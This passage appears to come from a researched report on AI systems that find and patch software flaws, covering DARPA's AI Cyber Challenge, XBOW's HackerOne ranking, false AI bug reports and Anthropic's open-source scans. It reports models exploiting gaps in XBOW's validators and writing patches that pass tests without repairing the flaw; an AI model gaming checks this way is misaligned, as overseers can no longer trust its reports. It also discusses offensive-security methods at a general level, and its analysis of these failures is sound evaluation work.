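Nearly all the finalists combined two ways of searching for flaws. In one, a fuzzer did the searching and a language model helped, for example by writing starting inputs. In the other, a language model looked for suspicious code and then tried to write an input that would make it fail. The two methods shared their inputs, so even an input that didn't make the code fail could give the fuzzer a better place to start.

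Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, put as many methods as it could into its system, Atlantis, keeping any technique that found something the others didn't. Atlantis combined several fuzzers with symbolic execution and with agents that wrote PoVs. It also used language models to write separate input generators for C and for Java, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). It had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Atlantis cost $103,300 to run during the final, more than any other team spent.

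The security company Trail of Bits took nearly the opposite approach with its system, Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into small, fixed steps and used a language model only where ordinary tools weren't good enough. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they thought mid-priced ones would do if the steps were small. For patches, one agent looked for the cause, another chose a strategy, another wrote the code, and another worked out what had gone wrong whenever a step failed. Buttercup cost $39,600 to run and came second.

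Theori gave its language models more freedom than any other team did. Its system, RoboDuck, kept a list of suspected flaws and organised all its work around them. To sort the list with little compute, it used the probability the model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence. One agent then looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to turn it into one that caused a crash. If RoboDuck couldn't produce a crash, it sometimes submitted a patch anyway, but only after at least 45 minutes and only if its other patches on the task had been doing well.

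This strategy lost Theori second place to Trail of Bits, which it would have beaten without penalties. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, compared with 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits, and the accuracy penalty took 16.3 points off its score. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, so they reflect how it decided what to submit more than how well it could repair code in general.

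### What fuzzing alone could find

Every system also used ordinary fuzzing, so the 54 finds alone don't show what the language models added. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer on the harnesses that led to planted flaws. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the experiment three times.

The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs tend to have stricter formats, and many of the planted Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. The organisers had also meant some of the C flaws to be easy to find. According to their notes, they planted the flaws in Wireshark and a few other projects to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

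The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java.

| | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the fuzzer alone in the later experiment | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer but found by at least one contest system | 22 |
| Missed by both | 7 |
| Total | 63 |

Since the systems found 54 in total, they must also have missed two of the flaws that the fuzzer could find.

The 22 are the final's best evidence of what language models contributed. Fifteen were in delta scans, where a model could read the change and reason about what it might have broken. Others required an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet file, or one that would still be valid after the program decompressed or decoded it. Fuzzers have trouble producing such inputs, but a model can read the decoding code and write a short program that reverses it.

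The systems contained more than a fuzzer and a language model, so the other parts could deserve some of the credit. Zhang and colleagues mostly credit the models, because Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain added little besides models to basic fuzzing, and each still found several flaws that the fuzzer missed. This seems reasonable, especially since the two teams that used directed fuzzing, an older way of steering a fuzzer towards chosen code, found no delta-scan flaw that every other team missed. But nobody has tested it by running the systems with the models switched off.

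The comparison is rough in other ways. The fuzzer had an advantage because it ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw and didn't have to handle dozens of tasks at once. But it might have found more with extra time or with the starting inputs some teams had collected.

Some of the flaws that every team missed show where the models of 2025 fell short. Triggering two flaws in curl required an input that passed through several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models' small mistakes added up across those steps. In PDFBox, one easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach deeper flaws, and no team's system temporarily patched the hang so that fuzzing could continue.

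### Why the most reliable system won

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams' scores to whether their systems kept running. Team Atlanta could therefore score almost 80% more than Trail of Bits even if the planted flaws were often easy.

Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but scored almost nothing after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The probable cause was Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each once compiled, or roughly a terabyte in total, enough to fill a system's disks. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. Atlantis also had a failure and scored nothing on the tasks for Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, but it kept working on everything else until the end.

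Other losses came from small differences between a team's checks and the organisers'. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that ran it once detected no crash and discarded a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably ran only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. Many of them belonged to Team Atlanta, and others worked for the organisers or rival teams, so they had an interest in the contest looking worthwhile. Their conclusion is easier to believe because it is unflattering to a contest about AI. The study also went through peer review, and Georgia Tech (2026) reported that it was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference.

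Team Atlanta, which won the finals, wrote that they felt more relief than excitement at the result, because a system that had to run for so long without help needed extreme reliability. Taesoo Kim, who led the team, recalled on DARPA's podcast that they had found a serious fault six hours before the deadline to submit their system and were fixing it at five in the morning.

### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

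A patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw. In the parcel locker example, a patch that rejected any input longer than a thousand characters would stop the five-thousand-character PoV. The program would pass its ordinary tests because customers could still collect their parcels, but nine characters would still open every door.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave a correct PoV for each of the 63 flaws to two patching agents: a simple one taken from Atlantis, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Both used language models from around the time of the contest. Automatic tests checked whether each patched program still compiled, no longer crashed on the PoV, and passed its functional tests. Two security experts then read the patches that passed.

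| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Wrong on expert review | Flaws correctly patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent from Atlantis | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |

Some of the wrong patches put a fixed limit on how many times a loop could repeat, when the problem was that the loop never ended. Others blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour.

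The best contest systems did better. Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' patches were wrong. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or had a language model review the patch. Shellphish got all of its patches right, but it submitted only eleven. Even if only one patch in six is wrong, a developer would have to read every patch before accepting it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests add better ways of judging whether a patch is correct, so some of the patches for the 43 flaws might also fail a careful review.

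### What the figure of $152 means

DARPA announced that the teams spent about $152 per competition task. It compared this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost per "task success", and any PoV, patch, verdict on a warning or bundle counted as a success. One system could therefore score four successes from a single flaw, and seven systems could score many more, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing one flaw.

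The slides also give the total spending as $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models, but they don't give the number of successes. At $152 per success, the total would cover about 2,360 successes and the language model spending about 540. The submission counts and accuracy rates in the study by Zhang and colleagues imply roughly 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. That is much closer to 540, so the $152 may cover only the language models and not the cloud computing, which was most of the cost. A count that included duplicates could perhaps reach 2,360, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw, but few people would call those separate successes.

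The table shows what the published totals come to with other denominators.

| Cost per... | Number | All spending ($359,000) | Language models only ($82,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task attempted by a team (7 teams, 53 tasks) | 371 | $970 | $220 |
| Correct submission, without duplicates | about 430 | $830 | $190 |
| Planted flaw found | 54 | $6,600 | $1,500 |
| Planted flaw patched | 43 | $8,300 | $1,900 |

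The last two rows overstate what a single user would pay, because seven teams each paid to find the same flaws and some of the money went on tasks with no planted flaws. None of the figures includes the engineers' time, which for most teams was two years of work. Although $152 isn't the price of finding a flaw, running such a system was still cheap compared with hiring experts for a week.

### Why the rise from 37% to 86% doesn't measure the models

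At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). DARPA compared these figures with the final's 86% and 68% to show how far the technology had advanced in a year. The language models had improved, but so much else had changed that the difference can't be attributed to them.

The final used different flaws from the semifinal. DARPA (2024) listed the semifinal's five projects as the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Only Tika returned for the final. The final also added delta scans, which gave a system a starting point for its search.

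The rules and resources also changed between the semifinal and the final. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes massive increases in time, computing and AI budgets, and the company rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch to use them. Teams had three practice rounds to fix their systems. The organisers switched to the standard OSS-Fuzz format, so existing tools worked with less preparation. In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had found its own PoV for the flaw. The final dropped this requirement, which helped systems that were better at patching flaws than finding them.

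One difference, however, favored the semifinal. DARPA tested nearly 40 systems there and counted a flaw as found if any of them found it, so there were many more chances to find each flaw than in the final. The semifinal rate was 37%, compared with 86% in the final.

The fuzzing experiment gives some idea of how much the conditions mattered. A fuzzer with no language model found 54% of the flaws planted for the final, a much higher share than all the semifinal systems combined found of the flaws planted for the semifinal. Measuring progress in the models would require running an old model and a new one in the same system, on the same flaws and with the same budget, which the contest didn't do.

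### What the contest did not test

The organisers supplied a harness that passed every proof of vulnerability (PoV) straight to the code under test. A real attacker has to get the input to that code through the rest of the program, on someone else's machine, which may have defences such as canaries. Some finalists called one component an "exploit" agent, but it only had to write an input that triggered the failure, without gaining control of anything.

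In this respect the 2016 contest was more demanding because its machines also had to attack each other, though *ATLANTIS* (2025) points out that they did so on simplified software. Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems in a later contest could attack one another's patches and also write their own harnesses, since people had prepared the harnesses that counted in the final.

No system tried to break into a live machine, and the scoring gave no points for a working exploit, so nobody knows how many of the 54 flaws the systems could have exploited.

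## What did XBOW's first place on HackerOne show?

XBOW tested live websites, unlike the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge. Oege de Moor founded the company that sells it, also called XBOW, in January 2024. The system automates penetration testing, in which a company has experts try to break into its systems to find weak points. De Moor said that a penetration test of a single system costs $18,000 on average and takes a few weeks, according to The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025).

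On 24 June 2025, XBOW announced that "the #1 hacker in the US is an AI", TechSpot reported. Its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. How well that rank measures the system's ability depends on how HackerOne awards points.

### How HackerOne ranks people

Everyone who reports flaws through HackerOne has a reputation, a running total of points that starts at 100. The table gives the main rules from HackerOne's *Reputation*, though they may have differed slightly in June 2025.

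| What happens to a report | Points |
|---|---|
| The company accepts it ("triaged") or fixes the flaw ("resolved") | +7 |
| The company also pays a bounty | +10 to +50 |
| Duplicate of someone else's report | −5 to +2 |
| "Informative", roughly meaning that it needs no action | 0 |
| "Not applicable" | −5, or 0 if the reporter closes it first |
| Spam | −10 |

The points for a bounty depend on how it compares with what the programme usually pays. A $600 bounty from a company that pays $300 on average could earn 50 points, while a $5,000 bounty from a company that pays $6,000 on average could earn only 15.

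A person can therefore climb the leaderboard by sending in many ordinary reports. A reporter earns 57 points for one flaw with a top bounty, but can earn 63 for nine flaws in programmes that pay nothing. A report marked "informative" takes up a company's time but doesn't reduce the reporter's points.

HackerOne also publishes two averages, defined in its *Signal & Impact*. Signal is the average reputation per report, from −10 to 7, excluding duplicates and informative reports. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, and covers only programmes that pay.

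HackerOne's *Leaderboards* lists separate rankings for total reputation, for reputation from high and critical flaws, and for each country. Viewers can filter most of them to show only bug bounties, only vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs), or both. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* describes another ranking, which multiplies reputation by a person's percentiles for signal and impact. Someone with 3,000 points, a signal percentile of 90 and an impact percentile of 40 would score 1,080 and rank below someone with 2,000 points and a percentile of 90 for both, who would score 1,620.

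### Which ranking XBOW led

XBOW ranked first on HackerOne's US reputation leaderboard, which gives impact no separate weight. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed this in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation score was nearly 25% higher than its closest human competitor's. The ranking presumably combined paid and unpaid programmes, because unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs) had accepted many of XBOW's reports.

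The country boards include only people who have selected a country in their settings, so the US board leaves out Americans who haven't. The boards also reset each quarter, according to FireCompass (2026), a security company whose own agent later competed on them. XBOW's first place therefore reflected only one quarter's reports.

In June XBOW claimed first place in the US and gave no world rank. On 18 August Waisman (2025), the company's head of security, wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had "reached #1 globally in Q2" the week before. The second quarter had ended on 30 June, so XBOW presumably moved up as companies accepted reports from that quarter. HackerOne had begun to list companies separately from individuals in early August, and Waisman didn't say whether XBOW was first among everyone or only among companies. HackerOne confirmed the US rank, but the evidence for the global rank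 is XBOW's own statement.

### How XBOW chose its targets

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of websites and other targets, too many for a young company to test thoroughly. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company built extra software to pick the most promising targets.

XBOW first had to work out what each programme allowed. Programmes write their rules for people, so XBOW used language models to extract the permitted web addresses, and staff corrected some of the results by hand. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners.

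The software then looked for more addresses belonging to each site and scored them all. The score reflected whether a site had a login form, how many pages and functions an outsider could reach, which technologies it used, and whether a firewall protected it.

Large companies often run many copies of one website, for instance to test changes before customers see them, and a flaw in one copy is probably in the others too. XBOW grouped these copies so that an agent could test one site from each group instead of testing for the same flaw in every copy. To find the copies, it used SimHash, which gives pages with similar content similar short fingerprints, and it also compared screenshots of the sites.

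In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, De Moor said each agent started from a web address, sometimes with extra information such as a login, and worked on its own until it reported an exploit or ran out of time. If a task took more than 100 attempts, he said, engineers took that as a sign that the system needed adjusting. Unlike Big Sleep, the agents had no access to their targets' source code, so they had to infer what was behind a page from how it responded.

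### How the validators checked a find

An agent that tests thousands of websites will produce mostly false reports unless its checks are extremely accurate. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained this in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* using the example of a test for a rare disease, and the same arithmetic applies to flaws. Suppose one in 10,000 of the places an agent checks has a real flaw, and a language model classifies each place correctly 99% of the time. In a million places, the model would correctly report 99 of the 100 real flaws. It would also wrongly report about 10,000 of the 999,900 places without one, so only about one report in a hundred would be real.

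Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, said that letting the model run commands to test its own suspicions didn't solve the problem. In one case, a misplaced quotation mark made an agent read the password file on its own machine, and the agent concluded that it had read the server's. To solve the problem, XBOW asked the agent for evidence that ordinary software could check.

The clearest example is cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser as though it came from the website. Suppose the parcel locker company's website has a search box, and the results page repeats the customer's search text. If the website doesn't neutralise the text before displaying it, an attacker can make a link in which the search text is a small program. When a customer follows the link, their browser runs the program, which could read their list of parcels.

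To report this flaw, the agent had to supply a link that would open a dialogue box with a preset message. A validator containing no AI then opened the link in a headless browser, which runs without a visible window and is controlled by other software. The report passed only if the box appeared and came from the right website.

Early versions of this validator had gaps, and the models found several. One version accepted a kind of address that ran code in the browser even if the website had no flaw. Dolan-Gavitt promised zero false positives in the title, but de Moor told CyberScoop that the false positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

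The validators also limited what XBOW could find. On its own copies of open-source programs, XBOW could hide a secret text where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that produced the text must have got past the program's protections. XBOW's staff hid such texts by hand to find a flaw in the permissions of Redmine, a project management program. But they couldn't hide anything on the websites of companies on HackerOne, where the validators had to work from the outside.

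This made some important flaws very hard to confirm. When the locker company's website shows someone a stranger's parcels, the page loads normally, and a validator can't detect that the parcels should have been private. De Moor described the same weakness with a medical website. Someone had to tell XBOW that prescriptions were private, and it didn't distinguish between a pharmacist, who may see many patients' prescriptions, and a patient, who may not see another patient's.

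XBOW also used the method on open-source software. Its researchers selected several thousand programs from Docker Hub, a public collection of ready-to-run software, and attacked each one 100 times for each of several types of flaw. Dolan-Gavitt said in August 2025 that they had reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more waiting. Just over half of the reported flaws were cross-site scripting. He found that tracking down the developers and sending them the reports was the hardest part to automate.

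### The 2024 comparison with human testers

Before it entered HackerOne, XBOW compared its system with human testers. Penetration-testing firms built 104 new tasks for the comparison, each with a hidden text that a tester could reach only by exploiting a flaw. XBOW then hired five professional testers and gave them 40 hours to attempt the tasks. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports the results.

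| Tester | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| XBOW | 85% |
| Principal tester, with over 20 years' experience | 85% |
| Staff tester, the next most senior | 59% |
| All five people together | 87.5% |

De Moor also pointed out that XBOW had finished in 28 minutes. That would be about 16 seconds per task if it had worked on one at a time, so it must have run many at once. He didn't say how much computing this took. The human testers had 40 hours for 104 tasks, or about 23 minutes per task, and may have failed some because they ran out of time. The principal tester did better than XBOW on the hardest tasks.

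XBOW, which was selling the system, commissioned the tasks, hired the testers and published the results. The tasks were new, so no model could have seen the answers in its training, but each task was certain to contain a flaw, whereas a real website may not. XBOW said it entered HackerOne partly because people had asked how the system would do on real websites, and because the companies that owned the sites would judge the reports themselves.

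### What happened to the reports

XBOW said it had submitted "nearly 1,060" reports. The outcomes in its post add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| New | 33 |
| Pending | 125 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Companies had accepted 433 of these reports, including both resolved and triaged ones. The acceptance rate depends on how one counts the duplicates and the 158 new and pending reports, which companies had not yet decided on.

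| Way of counting | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all reports | 433 of 1,044 | 41% |
| Accepted, leaving out undecided reports | 433 of 886 | 49% |
| Accepted, leaving out undecided reports and duplicates | 433 of 678 | 64% |
| Accepted or duplicate, leaving out undecided reports | 641 of 886 | 72% |
| Accepted, duplicate or undecided, out of all reports | 799 of 1,044 | 77% |

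The 72% figure is probably the fairest measure of whether XBOW could recognise a flaw, because most duplicates are presumably real flaws that someone else reported first. To measure how often a report described a flaw the company didn't already know about, 49% is better.

These figures don't fit XBOW's statement in the same post that program owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Even if companies later accepted every undecided report, they had already turned down 245, or 23%, as informative or not applicable. De Moor made a weaker claim to CyberScoop, that every bug reported to HackerOne had been validated. That fits the figures if he meant XBOW's own checks.

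Not all of the 245 reports were false alarms. XBOW said many of the informative reports went to programmes that exclude certain flaws, such as those in another company's software. It also said its own staff had closed most of the 36 reports marked not applicable, which would have avoided the five-point penalty. XBOW's signal may still have been close to the maximum of 7, because HackerOne leaves informative, duplicate and self-closed reports out of the average.

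Acceptance also varied greatly from company to company. One participant in a Hacker News discussion looked up XBOW's record and found that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of 24 closed reports, but AT&T only 3 of 43. Others pointed out that Disney's programme pays nothing and covers far more websites, and that AT&T excludes more kinds of flaw. In the same discussion, Dolan-Gavitt also attributed many of the rejections to programmes' policies. This seems plausible, but it means that XBOW's overall acceptance rate partly reflects which companies it reported to.

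### How serious the flaws were

XBOW gave severity ratings for its reports from the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Of these 885 reports, 296 (33%) were rated high or critical. XBOW said program owners assigned the ratings, but they can't have accepted all 885 reports. Only about 800 of XBOW's reports were accepted, duplicate or undecided, so at least 70 of the rated ones must have been marked informative or not applicable. The number of accepted high and critical flaws could be well below 296.

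Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. He contrasted hackers who make a living from many small bugs with those who look for a few critical ones, and put XBOW in the first group. CyberScoop gave XBOW's "reputation score" as around 17, but this was almost certainly its impact score, since its reputation must have been in the thousands. HackerOne awards 15 points for a bounty somewhat below a programme's average and 25 for one above it, so a score of 17 means XBOW's typical bounty was fairly ordinary.

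Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, looked at XBOW's profile and called its finds "surface material". De Moor disagreed and said the company would publish more complex examples. XBOW had already mentioned a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' product for connecting to a company's network remotely. According to XBOW, the flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

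The critics were probably right about the typical find. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all easy to test for and confirm with a program. XBOW's validators worked only on flaws of that kind. But common flaws can still do serious harm, and an attacker may need only one. A participant in the Hacker News discussion said that many easy flaws stay unfixed because top experts don't want to spend time on them.

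The same weakness remained more than a year later, according to HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), she said AI was good at finding familiar bugs at scale but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business operates, such as an exploitable refund process. In a HackerOne survey, 72% of researchers said such flaws were their fastest-growing category. HackerOne makes its money from the work of human researchers, so it has a reason to stress what they do better. But de Moor, who had a reason to stress what AI does well, had described much the same weakness in 2025.

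### How much people contributed

XBOW called its system fully autonomous and said it "requires no human input". This is accurate for an agent's work on a website once it has the address, but before and after that stage, people corrected the programmes' rules, designed the scoring of targets and wrote the validators.

XBOW's staff also read every report before it went out, because HackerOne requires a person to check what an AI system finds. XBOW's post doesn't say how many finds they rejected, which a participant in the Hacker News discussion called the glaring omission. To get 1,060 reports, the system would have produced about 1,180 candidates if staff rejected a tenth of them, or about 2,120 if they rejected half. In the second case, the acceptance rates above would depend as much on the reviewers as on the system.

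Another participant, who was developing a competing tool, complained that people had designed the system, built its attack tools and guided its decisions. Someone replied that those people hadn't been at the top of the leaderboard before they had the AI. That's a fair answer, although XBOW's engineers may never have tried to reach the top without it. The searching was automatic, and no small team could have tested so many websites by hand. But the result came from a system and its expert staff, and a model without them would probably have done much worse.

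### A company ranked beside individuals

Many people also objected that XBOW was a company competing with individuals. By June 2025 it had raised over $117 million, according to TechSpot. Prins agreed that there was a difference, telling CyberScoop that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. He said its use of AI wasn't unusual, since lots of hackers use it.

On 5 August 2025, HackerOne announced in *Hacking in the Age of AI* that its leaderboard would now rank individual researchers separately from "AI-powered collectives". Individuals can still use as much AI as they like, so the change separates companies from individuals more than it separates machines from people. The June result is now hard to repeat because a company's agent no longer shares a ranking with individual hackers.

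De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had so far earned less from bounties than it spent running its system, which he called "quite compute intensive and not cheap", though he expected the costs to fall. Part of the reason for the loss must be that so many of its accepted reports went to programmes that don't pay. The loss is a poor guide to what such a system would be worth to a criminal, who might gain far more from a break-in than a company pays for a report.

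Waisman announced in August that XBOW would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and would instead work on customers' software before its release, using HackerOne mainly to try out experimental features. He wrote that first place proved an AI could perform "at the highest level of security research", but it can't prove that, because a hacker can lead a reputation ranking by reporting many ordinary flaws. The ranking is better evidence that XBOW could find common flaws on real websites at a scale that no individual on the US board matched that quarter.

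### Other agents since XBOW

At least two other companies have claimed high places for their agents. HACKBOX announced in its own press release, *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026), that its product had come first in HackerOne's "monthly overall rankings for the fourth quarter of 2025". It's unclear which leaderboard this refers to, because a month and a quarter are different periods.

FireCompass gave more detail about its agent, which competed from April to July 2026 on a budget of $5,000 a month for models, cloud computing and human oversight. The company reported third place on the US board for the second quarter and second place, ahead of XBOW, for reputation from high and critical flaws. It also reported first place in two narrower rankings, one for newcomers and one for a single category of flaw. All of these were momentary peaks on boards filtered to show only businesses and web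 applications. The second-place ranking came from a snapshot on 17 July, less than three weeks into the new quarter.

According to *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), FireCompass' agent submitted 150 reports from April to June. Companies accepted 19 of them, or 13%, and another 58 were duplicates. At $5,000 a month, each accepted report cost about $790, not counting the work of building the agent. The company's founder concluded that attackers with a very small investment could be as powerful as the world's top hackers. Nineteen accepted reports are weak evidence for that claim, and reaching third place with so few suggests that the business board had little competition.

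## How many of the flaws reported by AI turned out to be real?

In the best-documented cases, the share of AI reports that described real flaws ranges from about one in ten to more than nine in ten. Much of that variation comes from differences in who checked the reports and what they counted as real. XBOW used automatic validators and had staff read every report, yet companies accepted only about half of the reports they had ruled on. Other people send developers whatever a model writes, without checking it.

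### Why most reports are false when flaws are rare

XBOW built its validators because even an accurate model produces mostly false reports when real flaws are rare. Suppose a model checks 100,000 places, 20 of them flawed, and flags 90% of the flawed places and 1% of the sound ones. It reports 18 real flaws and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports are correct.

Now suppose the model must also supply an input that triggers each flaw, and a validator discards the report if the input has no effect. The model succeeds for 15 of the 18 real flaws, and one of the 1,000 false reports passes by chance. The check therefore removes 999 false reports and three real ones, and 15 of the remaining 16 (94%) are real.

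The same calculation is quicker with odds. The initial odds that a given place is flawed are about 1 to 5,000. If the model flags the place, the odds rise to about 1 to 56, because the model flags flawed places 90 times as often as sound ones. If the reported flaw then passes the test, the odds rise to 15 to 1, because a real flaw is about 830 times as likely to pass as a false one.

The starting odds matter just as much. If developers have already fixed nine in ten of the flaws, only two remain. The same model and test would produce, on average, 1.5 real reports for every false one, and the share of real reports would fall from 94% to 60%. The same tool can therefore look much worse on well-maintained software.

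Developers have begun to insist on a working proof that a reported flaw is real. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, warns that reports without one will get low priority. According to CyberScoop, Bourzikas, head of security at the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that a bias towards speculative findings is reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" for a queue of reports that people have to sort.

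But a reproducible failure may not matter to security. Suppose the parcel locker crashes when its settings file contains a very long company name. Anyone can reproduce the crash, but only the locker company can edit the file, and anyone who can edit it can already open the doors, so the crash is a bug but not a vulnerability. Much of the disagreement about AI reports is over cases like this.

### False reports and curl's bug bounty

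Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for fetching data from web addresses that also featured in the AI Cyber Challenge final. From April 2019, curl paid for reports of flaws through HackerOne. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. The share of submissions that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from somewhat more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

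Stenberg put much of the blame on "AI slop", his term for worthless reports that people had generated with AI. Each report could take a long time to disprove, and he said this was a serious mental strain.

The 5% covers every submission, so it doesn't show how often AI-assisted reports were right. Stenberg could recognise only the obvious AI slop, and he presumed that AI had also misled the people behind many of the other bad reports. He suggested that reporters might have found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years, which would lower the rate with or without AI. Other open-source projects that paid bounties through HackerOne, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had no rise in reports comparable to curl's.

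curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to make them up, and left HackerOne. It later returned to the platform, according to Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026).

### What specialists found with the same technology

In 2025, while the false reports were still arriving, the Australian security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg the results of running a set of AI-assisted code analysers on curl. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings" in a note that Simon Willison reposted as *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. Stenberg had already made 22 fixes and had more than twice as many issues left to go through. Most were small bugs, and he thought one or two might be security flaws.

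Willison found 49 completed changes to curl that credited Rogers's data, and Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop* put the total at 50 real bugs. That October, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that after so much slop it was only fair to describe the technology's positive side too.

Rogers was a specialist using tools built for the job, and he presented his list as potential issues rather than proven vulnerabilities. Stenberg complained that many of the bounty reporters, by contrast, had twisted whatever they found into something critical and rarely helped to fix it.

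curl's developers went on to use several such tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. By May 2026, these had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. That is roughly one vulnerability for every twenty fixes.

### The Mythos scan of curl

A scan with Claude Mythos Preview prompted that post. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations, saying it was too dangerous to release. Stenberg signed a contract for access but never got it, and someone else ran the scan for him.

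The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg and curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one as a security flaw, which they rated low severity (Stenberg, 2026). Three were false positives that described shortcomings curl's documentation already mentioned. The fifth was a bug with no effect on security.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had, though he allowed that it might be a little better. According to daily.dev's summary, he still rated AI analysers far above traditional ones and urged every project to use them before attackers did.

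His verdict is fair for this scan, but curl was a poor test of the difference between models. Other AI tools had just checked the same code, which had also been fuzzed for years, so there may have been few flaws left for any model to find.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

AISLE, one of the companies whose tools had scanned curl, said it had found all 12 of the vulnerabilities that the developers of OpenSSL, the encryption library, announced with their release of 27 January 2026. OpenSSL's advisory credits AISLE's researchers with all 12. The developers rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The most serious was a buffer overflow in code that reads encrypted messages. According to the advisory, it could crash a program or possibly let an attacker run code.

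The OpenSSL advisory is good evidence that the flaws AISLE reported were real, because OpenSSL's developers had every reason to reject weak reports. The findings are also striking because people had examined OpenSSL closely since Heartbleed, an earlier flaw in the same library. But the advisory lists only the reports that developers accepted, so it can't be used to calculate what share of AISLE's reports were correct. It also credits people by name, so it is unclear how much of the work AISLE's system did by itself.

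### Anthropic's open-source scans

The largest public record comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes running totals for those scans. The table compares the totals for 22 May, reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, with those on Anthropic's dashboard, updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

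| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the projects' developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the developers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Published | 88 flaws with advisories | 733 advisories |

The November column covers every Claude model and goes back to November 2025, so the increase isn't all due to Mythos. The two figures in the last row are also counts of different things. The 88 in May were fixed flaws with a CVE or an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub. The 733 in November include advisories for flaws without a fix, and one flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory.

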